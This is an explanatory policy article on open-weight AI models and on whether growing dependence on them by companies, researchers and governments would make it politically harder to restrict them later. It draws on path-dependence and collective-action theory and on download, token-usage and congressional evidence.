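# Dependence on open-weight AI models as an obstacle to restricting them later

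## What are open-weight models, and what is the "safe now, dangerous later" position?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an answer. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. A developer sets them by training the model on many examples, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

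A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Other people use the model through a website or programming interface run by the developer or a licensed host, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut customers off. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published model weights. People have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether governments should limit such publication, and a common answer is that they should not do so yet.

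Openness comes in degrees. CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, considers a model open if its weights are available, whatever the developer does with the training data, code and documentation. Many people, including several quoted below, say "open source" when they mean open-weight, but the two differ. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, both of which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for questions of control because people need them to run or change a model.

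### Why nobody can recall published weights

People who download weights often alter them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. A model altered in any of these ways is called a derivative model. Customizing a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

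Removing safeguards also takes few resources. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered version. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and they warn that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

A developer who regrets a release has few options. A repository such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can take the files down, but people who already have them can share them in other ways. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA notes was designed so that no single party could control it. The developer also cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own machines. Licences forbid some uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues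 cite Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted even though the licence prohibited it.

Releasing a model's weights is not entirely irrevocable. NTIA observed in 2024 that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests can reach them. This means of control has since weakened. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the 816-billion-parameter model it published in October 2026 runs on two Apple desktop computers. A company serving thousands of customers will still want a data center, but a small group using a model privately may not need one.

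### Four kinds of rule

"Restricting open models" can mean several different things, and much confusion comes from running them together. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, offers a useful way in. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026) he separates what the developer, the repository, the product builder and the user of an open model each control. Rules can act at each of those points, and four kinds matter here:

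- Release rules limit the publication of new weights. They bind the developer, and they take effect before any copy is in circulation. An example is mandatory safety testing before release, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported in a statement of July 2026.
- Hosting rules limit who may store, distribute or serve weights that are already public. An order to Hugging Face to remove a model would be one. It would bind repositories and cloud companies, and would leave private copies where they are.
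- Business-use rules limit what companies may run, buy or build into products. A law forbidding banks to use a named model, whoever made it, would be a pure case.
- Country-of-origin rules single out models by where their developer is based. In July 2026, according to reports that Amodei cited, US officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Such a ban would be a country-of-origin rule and a business-use rule at once.

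A release restriction applies to models that nobody outside the developer has yet. "Use restriction" here means a rule on either hosting or business use, because both apply to weights that have already been released. A government can limit any of these rules to models from a particular country. For example, it could tell American repositories to stop carrying Chinese weights.

Kinds of restriction differ in whom they hurt and what they prevent. A business-use rule immediately affects firms that have built on a model, while a release restriction lets them keep the models they already run but denies them the successors. Amodei argued that the reported business-use ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Someone can therefore consistently favour one kind of rule and oppose another, as he does.

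### Who holds the position, and in what form

The "safe now, dangerous later" position is that open release is acceptable at models' current capabilities, but that developers or governments should restrict it once models reach some level of danger. During the first American debate on open release, CSET remarked that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more capable ones. People who hold this position disagree about who should set the threshold and what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

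Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a company's version of this position in an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he was inclined to keep publishing models but had not committed to releasing everything. Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and release seemed irresponsible. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract and suggested that the question was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel objected that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a mitigation away. Zuckerberg agreed, then argued that concentrating AI in a few hands might be as dangerous as spreading it.

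So the 2024 line was not tied to any measurement, and the criterion Zuckerberg offered works least well once the weights are public. His version assumes that Meta will recognise the change before it publishes, and that it will then give up a release it wants to make. It also does not cover other developers. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

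Meta has gone back and forth since then. Özcan and colleagues recorded that in 2025 it released its most advanced series of models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. That July, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models because outsiders could use its API only by invitation.

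There is little evidence that Meta was acting on the 2024 promise with Muse Spark. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that some open releases would resume, and he gave as the reason that the company's new AI lab was now up and running. The essay also called restricting the current open ecosystem "a mistake". Axios's *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was releasing the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. A month later, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, Zuckerberg described labs that train more advanced models without releasing them as a danger in themselves, but conceded that Meta does not open everything either.

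The August essay also changed what would count as a reason to stop, from a change in capability, as in 2024, to harm that has already begun. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wrote that there are few precedents to show how likely the harm is, and that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", Meta and others should adjust. This approach works only if the first incidents are small enough to learn from and the adjustment is still effective when the weights involved are already on thousands of machines.

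Meta's formal procedure is stricter than that sentence. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta may release a model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it reported that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds for release, but the full evaluation report was still to come. A written threshold improves on the feeling Zuckerberg described in 2024. Meta still writes the threshold and runs the process, though the August essay gives the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review each release against them.

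The US government adopted a version of this position in NTIA's report of July 2024, which is no longer current policy. President Biden had asked for the report in an executive order of October 2023, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) advised the government to monitor for risks but refrain from restricting the weights of "currently available systems". The full report recommended that the government first collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits, then evaluate it against benchmarks and thresholds, and then act, if necessary by restricting access to models.

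Part of the plan was meant to make waiting safe. NTIA wanted the government to measure how long capabilities take to reach open models after they appear in the leading closed ones. If closed models come first, they serve as a warning, and the lag is the time available to respond. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026 Amodei was writing that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, and many of the Chinese companies that practise it publish their weights. If the lag is that short, the government has very little time to pass a law before a new capability reaches open models.

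NTIA acknowledged that, without better monitoring, the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released the models in question. Its version of the position therefore assumes that an agency will keep monitoring for years, through changes of administration, and that the government can act on the evidence before the models are released. The first assumption was soon in doubt, because President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the report came out.

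Amodei's statement for Anthropic bases the position almost entirely on capability rather than timing. "Open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good," he wrote, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open models, an accusation then circulating alongside an industry letter defending them. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he wanted those tests to determine whether open weights add danger. He leaned towards thinking they do in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to deploy.

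Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, which is a reason to read the statement with some care. Its proposal does avoid the flaw that NTIA admitted in its own plan, because models would be tested before their weights are released. But it is demanding, because somebody must have the authority to test models and refuse their release, and must be willing to refuse a popular one. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. He thinks this may be possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too.

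Buytaert, who places himself firmly in the open-weights camp, reaches a similar conclusion. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that makes mass-casualty harm much easier, but he believed one was "just a matter of time". He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or channel. The second condition gets harder to meet as more developers in more countries publish capable models, so by the time a government has clear evidence of the danger, blocking a release may no longer help.

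All of these people expect to learn in time that a model is dangerous, and they mostly disagree about how. Özcan and colleagues doubt that they will. They write that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm "could be a costly mistake". The position also requires someone to act on that knowledge. NTIA wanted a government "prepared to act", Zuckerberg promised that Meta would hold back, and Amodei's tests matter only if a failed test stops a release. Each version assumes that someone will still be able to impose a restriction by then.

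The objection is that restricting open models gets harder the longer governments wait, because each year of open release leaves more companies, researchers and governments with something to lose from a restriction. By the time a model is dangerous enough to justify one, too many of them may depend on open models for any government to impose it.

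## How could dependence on open models make later restrictions harder?

The argument behind this objection has six steps:

1. Open models are cheap and good enough for many jobs, so companies, researchers and governments adopt them.
2. The adopters invest in them. They fine-tune the models, build products around them, buy hardware and train staff.
3. Losing the models, or the supply of new ones, would therefore cost the adopters money, time or quality.
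4. The groups that would lose organise against a restriction.
5. When a model starts to look dangerous, legislators compare a visible, immediate loss with an uncertain harm.
6. They reject the restriction, or pass one with so many exemptions that it does little.

Steps 1 to 3 are about dependence, meaning the loss users would bear if they could no longer have a model or its successors. A company that could replace its open model in an afternoon uses the model but does not depend on it. Researchers can measure these three steps today. Steps 4 and 5 are also empirical, but they concern political behaviour, so the evidence has to come from earlier disputes. Step 6 is a prediction, and a legislature might still pass the restriction even if the first five steps are true.

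The argument also assumes that opposition to a restriction grows faster than the evidence of danger. If someone used an open model to kill thousands of people, the harm would no longer be uncertain, and step 5 would probably fail. So the argument applies mainly to the period when tests suggest that a model is dangerous but nobody has yet done great harm with it. People who hold the "safe now, dangerous later" position want governments to act during this period.

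Several writers have stated parts of this argument. Özcan and colleagues want governments to require safety assurances for powerful open releases before "the window for meaningful intervention closes", though mainly because progress is fast and released models can't be recalled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI and existential risk, treats the choice between open-weight and proprietary platforms as an early decision that constrains later ones. On the Lawfare podcast, Ben Brooks raised the possibility of China using open models to "create dependencies on Chinese industry". The political steps are clearest in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article about technology in general, which relies on a theory decades older than open-weight AI. It argues that by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with an interest in the technology have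 formed and obstruct control.

### Why leaving gets more expensive

The argument that dependence on open models makes later restrictions harder relies on a narrow definition of path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson defines a path-dependent process as one in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. Many social scientists use the term more broadly, to mean little more than that early choices shape later ones.

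He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first three draws are red, four of the five balls are then red, and the next draw has an 80 percent chance of being red. The mix in each urn eventually stabilises, but it differs from urn to urn and depends heavily on the first few draws. A change in either direction therefore has a larger effect if it comes early.

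Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern in technology. All four could plausibly hold for open models:

- Set-up costs are large. A hospital that buys servers to keep patient records in-house needs models that it can run on them, which rules out most closed ones.
- People learn by using the technology. Engineers find out where a model fails and write tests and instructions to suit it.
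- Each user benefits when others make the same choice. A popular family of models attracts more software, more derivative models and more companies willing to host it.
- People choose what they expect others to choose. A company is more likely to build on open models if it expects good new ones to keep coming.

The strength of these effects is less clear. Pierson stresses that not every technology has them, and he discusses critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, who think that markets usually prevent costly lock-in because investors look ahead. By their reasoning, a company that expects a restriction on open models could keep a closed alternative ready. Pierson replies that foresight helps less when the benefits of a better path go to people other than the investor. Companies also have little reason to pay for a fallback, because nobody has told them when a restriction might come or which models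 it would cover.

How hard it is to switch also depends on the replacement. Moving from a Chinese open model to an American one may take some testing and a new round of fine-tuning, but a company whose data cannot leave its own network may be unable to move to a closed model at all. Pierson notes that governments sometimes push a whole society onto a new path, as Britain's did when it enacted a shift to metric units. He thinks this was possible because the switch was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to move together. A rule that moves users from one country's open models to another's might resemble the metric case if good substitutes exist, but a rule that ends the use of open models altogether would not.

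### Who would organise

People with something to lose do not always fight to keep it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group usually will not work for their common interest. Everyone in the group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped to win it, so each member would rather leave the work to others. Large groups therefore need coercion or a separate reward for members who take part, while small groups can often act without either.

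Olson used this to explain the influence of business in American politics. Most industries contain few firms, so they organise easily, while consumers and taxpayers number in the millions and mostly do not. A small industry can therefore win a tariff or a tax loophole at everyone else's expense. He cites a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. The theory is often summarised as concentrated losers defeating diffuse winners. With open models, the winners from a restriction would be everyone whom an attack might otherwise have harmed. Each would gain a small reduction in risk and would never know whether the law had protected them.

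The losers from a restriction are harder to classify. The companies that build on open models may be numerous and scattered across industries, and Olson expected large groups like this to stay quiet. Cloud companies, chip makers and model developers are few and large, so Olson would expect them to lobby. He thought a single big firm with a unique interest would lobby even on its own. The users with the most to lose may therefore contribute little to the campaign against a restriction, while suppliers with other sources of income lead it.

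Even then, the users would still have a voice. Olson held that large groups get their political power as a by-product of organisations that exist for other reasons. The American Medical Association, for instance, attracted doctors with journals and help in malpractice suits, and used the strength this gave it to lobby. A later review essay, *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, discusses a version in which a firm sells a private good and spends the profits on a public one. A company that earns money by hosting open models could likewise spend its profits on defending them, and its customers would benefit at no extra cost. Existing organisations can also take up the cause. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, responded to the July 2026 reports of possible restrictions with *Openness Made All of This Possible*, which asked what "walling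 it off would cost us".

Olson's theory also gives a reason to doubt step 6. Olson thought particular industries have disproportionate power over questions that matter mainly to them, but that business as a whole lacks such power over broad national questions. Restricting open models could become a broad question. It would also divide the industry, because the companies that sell closed models are also few and large, and some of them would gain customers. The theory does not predict which side will win when both have concentrated interests.

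### Why legislators might give way

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) reviews research on "policy feedback", the process by which a policy changes later politics. Policies often create benefits, or "spoils", and recipients organise to keep or enlarge them. For example, after the United States first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand further increases.

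Pierson's comparison of two attempts to cut public pensions is closer to the present question because it shows the effect of time. Since 1939, American Social Security had used current workers' contributions to pay current retirees. If Ronald Reagan had moved the country to private pensions, one generation would have had to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson thinks this made any major privatisation unthinkable. Britain's equivalent scheme was less mature because alternating governments had kept changing course in the 1960s and 1970s. Margaret Thatcher therefore did not face the same obstacle, and she shifted much of Britain's pension provision to the private sector.

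A government that restricts open models early would be in roughly Thatcher's position, and one that waits would be in roughly Reagan's. But many software companies can change models within months, whereas retirees cannot go back and save for their old age. So the comparison shows that old commitments can block a reform, but not that commitments to AI models are strong enough to do so. Pierson also writes that nobody knows how common such feedback is, because most of the evidence consists of persuasive individual cases.

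Pierson studied benefits that governments create, whereas companies such as Meta and DeepSeek give away open models without any vote. Recipients have the same motive to defend a benefit whoever provides it, but a company can decide on its own to stop releasing open models, as Meta did for a time with Muse Spark.

Step 5 depends on what legislators notice. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people usually anticipate an innovation's benefits, which arrive soon and go to identifiable users, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. Pierson's 2000 article adds that politicians discount the distant future because voters judge them on the recent past. Changing course burdens people now, and the benefits usually come later, under another politician. Pierson quotes a remark attributed to David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, about not wanting to waste political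 capital in 1981 on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

For AI, this may matter less than it did for pensions. Models improve quickly enough that a danger could appear within one electoral term, so the legislator who ignores it may also have to answer for it. The greater difficulty is that nobody can identify the attacks that a restriction prevented, while a company that has lost its model can describe its losses to a committee.

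Opponents of a rule can also exploit uncertainty about the facts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing the stock can bear. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, so people overfish even under laws designed to prevent it. Tests of dangerous capability are also open to interpretation. An evaluator might find that a model gives a novice some help with a biological weapon, and the companies that depend on the model could argue that the help is too small to count. They could accept the law in principle and still dispute every finding that would trigger it.

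A restriction can also end up ineffective because the state needs expertise. Pierson (1993) notes that when a regulator relies on information and skilled staff that an industry controls, the industry gains influence over the rules. An agency that tests AI models would probably need help from the people who build them.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called the second half of this problem entrenchment.

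The dilemma is easy to overstate. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions in it, about timing, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable. The assumption about knowledge can be challenged for AI, because a developer can test a model for known dangers, such as the ability to help make a pathogen, before publishing it rather than waiting for an accident. Tests cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and their results may be hard to interpret, but they weaken the first half of the dilemma.

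*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators in rich democracies have often caught up with entrenched technologies. They began to clean up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Tighter controls on American coal power reduced the estimated number of deaths it caused each year through respiratory illness from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Advocates of control often lost at first, but their case became stronger as the harm grew and the remedies got cheaper.

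Those successes depended on conditions that open models may not meet. The harm has to build up gradually, and the article counts a late recovery as a success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible. Regulators also have to be able to reach those they regulate. Nuclear power has a good safety record partly because a small number of competent organisations run the plants, whereas anyone may be running an open model. Regulators also made cars and power stations cleaner without taking them away from anyone, but a developer cannot add a safeguard to a copy of a model that somebody else controls.

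If governments later fail to restrict open models, that would not prove that dependence was the cause. Pierson points out that political institutions make most changes difficult, for example by requiring supermajorities. A legislature that struggles to pass any law about AI would struggle to restrict open models even if nobody relied on them. Testing the argument would require showing that dependent groups changed the result, perhaps by comparing countries or bills in which their stakes differed. Even this would miss restrictions that nobody proposed. Pierson observed in a 1993 article that when people are deeply committed to one path, usually nobody proposes the alternative any more.

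### What each group would lose

The strength of the opposition depends on which of the four kinds of rule a government chooses. The table lists each group's likely losses, based on what the group does with open models rather than on survey data. The last column assumes a ban on domestic businesses using one foreign country's models, like the reported American plan for Chinese models.

| Group | Release rule | Hosting rule | Business-use rule | Country-of-origin rule |
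|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application companies | Future upgrades; current products keep running | Rented access; companies with their own machines can continue | The model inside the product, which they must rebuild | The cost of moving to another open model, if one is good enough |
| Hosts and cloud firms | New models to offer | The service itself, for any model covered | Business customers | Income from the banned models, less whatever the replacements bring in |
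| Chip makers | Some future demand from people who run their own models | Sales to hosts, perhaps offset by sales to closed developers | Sales to companies that run their own models | Little, if users run other models on the same chips |
| Model developers | The freedom to publish, and the users and influence it brings | Their main channel of distribution | Business users and any income from supporting them | The market, for the foreign developers; domestic rivals gain |
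| Academics | New models to study and modify | Models too large for their own computers | Little, unless they work with companies | Little directly; more if the rule also covers research or hosting |
| Ministries | Better base models for national projects | Commercial hosting; a state data center could continue if exempt | Products from suppliers that use the models | Suppliers that use the banned models |

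A rule restricting the hosting of open-weight models would hurt academics even if the weights stayed public. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers lack the computing power to run large open-weight models. If nobody hosts a model, it is almost as inaccessible to these researchers as a closed one.

Rules on business use are likely to meet the widest opposition, since they could force banks, hospitals and software companies to replace working products at the same time. Olson's theory suggests that such a varied group would find it hard to organise. But in a case cited in Pierson's 1993 article, American regulations of the early 1970s that applied across many industries made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to found or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable. Companies unaffected by a narrow rule have less reason to oppose it.

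Rules that restrict models by country of origin divide the opposition, because domestic developers may welcome losing a foreign competitor. Opponents can still appeal to wider interests. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares the bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice.

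### Existing weights and new releases

The most important difference between the rules is that a release restriction affects new releases, while a use restriction affects weights that people have already downloaded. Someone who says that "too many people depend on open models" to restrict them may be thinking of the weights already downloaded, but most "safe now, dangerous later" proposals involve restricting new releases.

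Users will probably resist a restriction on new releases less than a restriction on using models they already have. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year running an open model. Switching to a closed one would raise that to $500,000 and require a $400,000 rebuild of its product. A ban on using the open model would cost the company an extra $700,000 in the first year. A ban on new releases would cost it nothing that year, because its product would work as before. Its later losses would depend on how much better the next open model would have been and whether the company would have adopted it.

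Restricting only models above a danger threshold would reduce the loss further. Developers could keep publishing models below the threshold, and users could keep fine-tuning the models they already had. A company that uses a model to sort invoices has little need for one that can design a virus, although it may want that model's other abilities.

Users who expect better open models could still oppose a restriction on new releases. People who buy servers or train engineers for open models do so partly because they expect the models to improve, and a restriction would reduce the value of that investment. Competition makes this worse, because a company whose open model stops improving may lose customers to rivals using better closed models, even if its own model works as well as before. A company that only uses its model for a simple task, such as sorting invoices, might not be affected for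 years.

Some people do argue for continued open releases. In the blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson treats the decline in such releases as a problem in itself. He values open models as a user, because sensitive data can stay on the premises, users can adapt the models, and hosting companies generally charge less than a tenth of the price of the leading closed models for the same amount of text. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models at the highest level of capability, even though it concedes that a release may be impossible to undo. These pieces show that new releases have advocates, but not how many companies agree with them or whether a company that merely uses open models would spend money defending future releases. Lobbying by such companies over future models would be much better evidence.

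Suppliers have a more direct interest in new releases. New models give hosts something to sell and chip makers a reason to expect demand, and a release restriction binds the developers that publish weights. These are the small groups of large firms that Olson expected to organise. A release restriction would therefore probably have fewer opponents than a use restriction, but they would include the best-organised ones. Some suppliers would object even if no user depended on open models. Dependence helps them because users who rely on open models bring them revenue and give them a sympathetic case to put to legislators.

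Opposition could also grow after the law passed. If the threshold stayed fixed while closed models improved, users who lost nothing at first would see their open models fall further behind. A government might therefore find a release restriction easier to pass than to maintain, though the institutional obstacles that make new laws hard to pass would also make the restriction hard to repeal.

Release restrictions face weaker resistance, but this helps a government only if it acts before a developer publishes a dangerous model. After that, the government has to regulate hosting and business use instead, which would take working products away from their users.

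## How much do companies and researchers depend on open models?

Companies and researchers use open models heavily, but it is much harder to measure how much they depend on them. Published statistics mostly count downloads, modifications and requests. Almost none measure what users would lose if the models were gone. The best evidence about that comes from three American companies that answered questions from Congress in 2026.

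### Downloads and derivatives

Most adoption statistics start from Hugging Face data. In August 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, announced more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months. Fortune (2026) compared this with Hugging Face's own 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure is self-reported and hard to reconcile with independent counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and put Qwen's total up to March 2026 at close to a billion. Alibaba may be counting more models or more websites. The report does confirm that Chinese models lead. By its count, they overtook American models in the summer of 2025 and were more than 400 million downloads ahead by the following March.

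Even the countries' shares of downloads are uncertain. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that two US House committees published on 20 November 2026, put Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found only 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States in its most recent year, but it covers an earlier period and assigns another 23.8 percent to an "International/Online" category not tied to any one country. Researchers also have to decide whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese when someone else republishes it. Unsloth, for example, is a community account that uploads compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's.

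Download counts are a poor measure of dependence. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts is counted many times, while a company that serves a million customers from one saved copy is counted once. The counts also combine small and large models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date. The leading open models, which are the ones that worry governments, have hundreds of billions, so a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities would not affect most downloads.

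In the same analysis, none of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026. New models need time to climb such a ranking, but old ones are evidently good enough for a lot of work, or are built into software that nobody has updated. Either way, the people using them would hardly notice a halt to new releases.

Derivative models are better evidence of investment, because each one took some work to make. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and developers had been adding 180 to 210 a day. But the work can be as little as running a compression program, and most uploaded models have few users, with roughly 85.6 percent downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to theCUBE Research. The count also leaves out derivatives that companies make for themselves and never publish, which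 matter most for dependence.

Hugging Face (2026) also reports that more than 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its site. An account might mean that one engineer is trying out models or that a whole product line uses them. A survey of how long companies would need to replace each open model they run would be more informative than all of these counts.

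### What developers run

Token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies, are a closer measure of actual work. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. In May 2026, seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models came from Chinese companies, according to Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. In October, Chinese models held the top three places, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* cites a CNBC finding from July that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens businesses sent through American developer platforms in every week since early February, peaking at 46 percent.

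These figures sort models by country, so they leave out American open models and may include Chinese models that are closed. They also miss companies that run models on their own machines or buy directly from a closed developer. Chinese models' share of tokens can also differ greatly from their share of spending. Fortune (2026) listed prices of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If every token from a Chinese model cost $0.87 per million and every other token cost $50 per million, a 46 percent share of tokens would be less than 2 percent of spending. Real prices are closer together, but cheap models do attract bulk work that nobody would pay a leading model's price for.

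OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reported that DeepSeek's share of use on OpenRouter had risen from around 9 percent in January 2026 to nearly 20 percent. Customers who adopted DeepSeek this quickly could probably also replace it quickly, so the rise is evidence that they use it heavily but, if anything, depend on it little.

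People often repeat a much larger number, that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was quoted in the press in August 2025 as saying there was "an 80% chance" that the startups pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. His estimate covered only companies seeking money from one firm, and "using" could mean anything from building a weekend prototype to relying on the model for the core of a product.

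The remark is also ambiguous. Casado may have meant all the startups that pitch, or only those that had already chosen an open model. On the second reading, if a quarter of startups used open models and 80 percent of that quarter used Chinese ones, only 20 percent of all startups would be using Chinese models. The remark is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers led among open models in Silicon Valley by mid-2025, but it does not measure how many startups use them or indicate how many would struggle to stop.

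### What three companies told Congress

*Beijing's AI Playbook* comes closer to measuring dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China spent seven months examining Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They obtained documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings from company staff. The committees call the three cases illustrative, and they did not choose them at random. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) traces the inquiry to a remark by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

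Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny gives the same figures from the committees' report and adds that the summarising model is fine-tuned. Heavy use does not necessarily make a model hard to replace.

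Airbnb says that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones. It told CNBC this in July 2026 and repeated it to Reuters in November, just before the committees published. The statement and the volumes can both be accurate, because Airbnb did not specify whether "activity" means tokens, spending or the number of models. Airbnb built its customer service agent on 13 models, the Washington Examiner reported, and only one of them was Alibaba's. Measured by spending, Qwen would look small whatever its role, because Airbnb pays only to run the model and pays Alibaba nothing.

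"US-origin" models can also be open. Chesky told Bloomberg in May that Airbnb was mainly using a variety of open-source models, including American ones. So Airbnb may depend on open models much more than on Chinese ones, and restricting all open models could hurt it more than banning Chinese models would.

DoorDash gave the most useful evidence because it estimated how long replacement would take. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way. A family needed only $5,000 in computing and serving costs to count, so all 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash said one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

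DoorDash was answering lawmakers who disapproved of its choice of models, so it had reason to play down its reliance. It also had reason not to promise to replace the models quickly, since Congress might then demand it. Still, the contrast between the two answers is probably real, because it matches how the company uses the models. The committees warn in their foreword that replacing derivatives of Chinese models "can take months of work". DoorDash's evidence supports that for one model and contradicts it for most of the company's other uses.

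Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model it sells in Cursor, by further training an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers did not know they were using a Chinese open model, so a survey of them would not have revealed it. If the base model were restricted, customers could move to another coding tool, but Anysphere would have to rebuild Composer on a different base.

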